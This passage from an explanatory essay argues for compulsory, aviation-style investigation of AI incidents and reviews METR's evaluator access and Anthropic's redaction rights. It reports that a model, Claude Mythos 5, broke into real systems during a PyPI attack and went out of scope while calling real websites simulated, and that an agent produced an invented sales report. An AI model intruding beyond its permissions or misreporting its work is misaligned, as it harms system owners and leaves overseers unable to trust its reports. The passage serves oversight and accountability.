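Those extra transcripts help investigators judge what a model knew. If Claude Mythos 5 also called obviously real websites simulated when it had nothing to gain, its statements during the PyPI attack would look more like general confusion and less like an excuse. An investigator who saw only the attack transcript couldn't check whether it had done so.

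The investigation has already improved Anthropic's own search. The company found the transcripts containing the fourth intrusion while assembling material for METR.

### Who decides what the public may read?

Even when reviewers have good access, outsiders may still be unable to check their findings. METR has worked at Anthropic under different publication terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a company report for METR. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact anything in it, but it made no redactions.

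Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily in a later study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the fact that redactions had been made.

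A third arrangement began in October. Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

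The companies' main argument for keeping some control is that full publication could do harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the research study on similar grounds, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster.

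This argument is reasonable for research methods but less convincing for evidence of what a model knew. A passage in which an agent recognises that Hugging Face is out of scope does little to help competitors train a model. Developers do worry that rivals could train on their models' raw reasoning, but a hundred short excerpts could hardly help rivals much more than thirty.

Protecting victims, whose data may be in the transcripts, is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it justifies limiting only the public's access, not investigators'.

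Companies might also stop inviting investigators who embarrass them. METR says in a footnote to its OpenAI report that it didn't want to deter companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but it is also a good argument against relying on invitations, because an investigator with a legal right to return wouldn't have this concern.

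In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues for more disclosure. She points out that the science of loss-of-control risk is immature and has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. In her view, it is therefore too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims, and safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The same applies to conclusions about what a model knew. If METR concluded that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, other researchers would need the follow-up questions and rerun results to judge whether that was right.

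Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful on access but weak on independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, while banks don't choose their examiners.

### The model from aviation

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies should give outsiders the kind of access that other industries already allow. She argues that if outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property, they can examine AI.

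In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents. It can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and relevant records until the board takes custody of or releases them. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board determines the probable cause.

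Aviation has ways to address two of the AI companies' concerns. Federal law bars the board from publicly releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish transcripts of the relevant parts. Investigators of an AI incident could similarly read all the raw reasoning and publish only the passages that support their findings.

To encourage candour, aviation also separates investigation from blame. Under the international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. US law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for AI would make it less risky for a company to admit that its model knew the data was false. The injured party could still sue, but would have to prove the case with other evidence.

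Anthropic's experience supports giving the final word to someone outside the company. Its July explanation was more favourable to the company than its September one. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, also points to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim. It deserves credit for correcting itself, but it did so voluntarily, and a company that never ran the reruns would not have known there was anything to correct.

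The strongest objection to compulsory investigations is that they might discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own transcripts. If a discovery could lead to a federal investigation, another company might search less thoroughly or keep its logs for only a week. Protection from blame would only reduce this incentive, because the company would still lose customers over an embarrassing finding.

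A duty to keep records is at least as important as a right to investigate. Aviation rules require airliners to carry flight recorders, so investigators usually have data that the airline didn't choose to collect. Without a similar rule for AI, an investigator with full legal powers might find that the raw chain of thought had expired and the company had deleted the model.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Rerunning a proprietary model normally requires the developer's computers and often its staff, so an investigator would have to supervise the company's experiments, much as aircraft manufacturers help to test parts. There are also far too many faulty agents to investigate all of them. A public body could reasonably start with break-ins to real systems and leave cases such as an invented sales report to the companies involved.

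For the order report, the manager therefore depends on contracts. The company could require its software supplier to keep the exact tokens for a year and to have the model's developer keep the raw reasoning for the same period. Evaluators embedded at the developer wouldn't be a substitute, at least under Anthropic's current terms, because the order agent's transcript is customer data.
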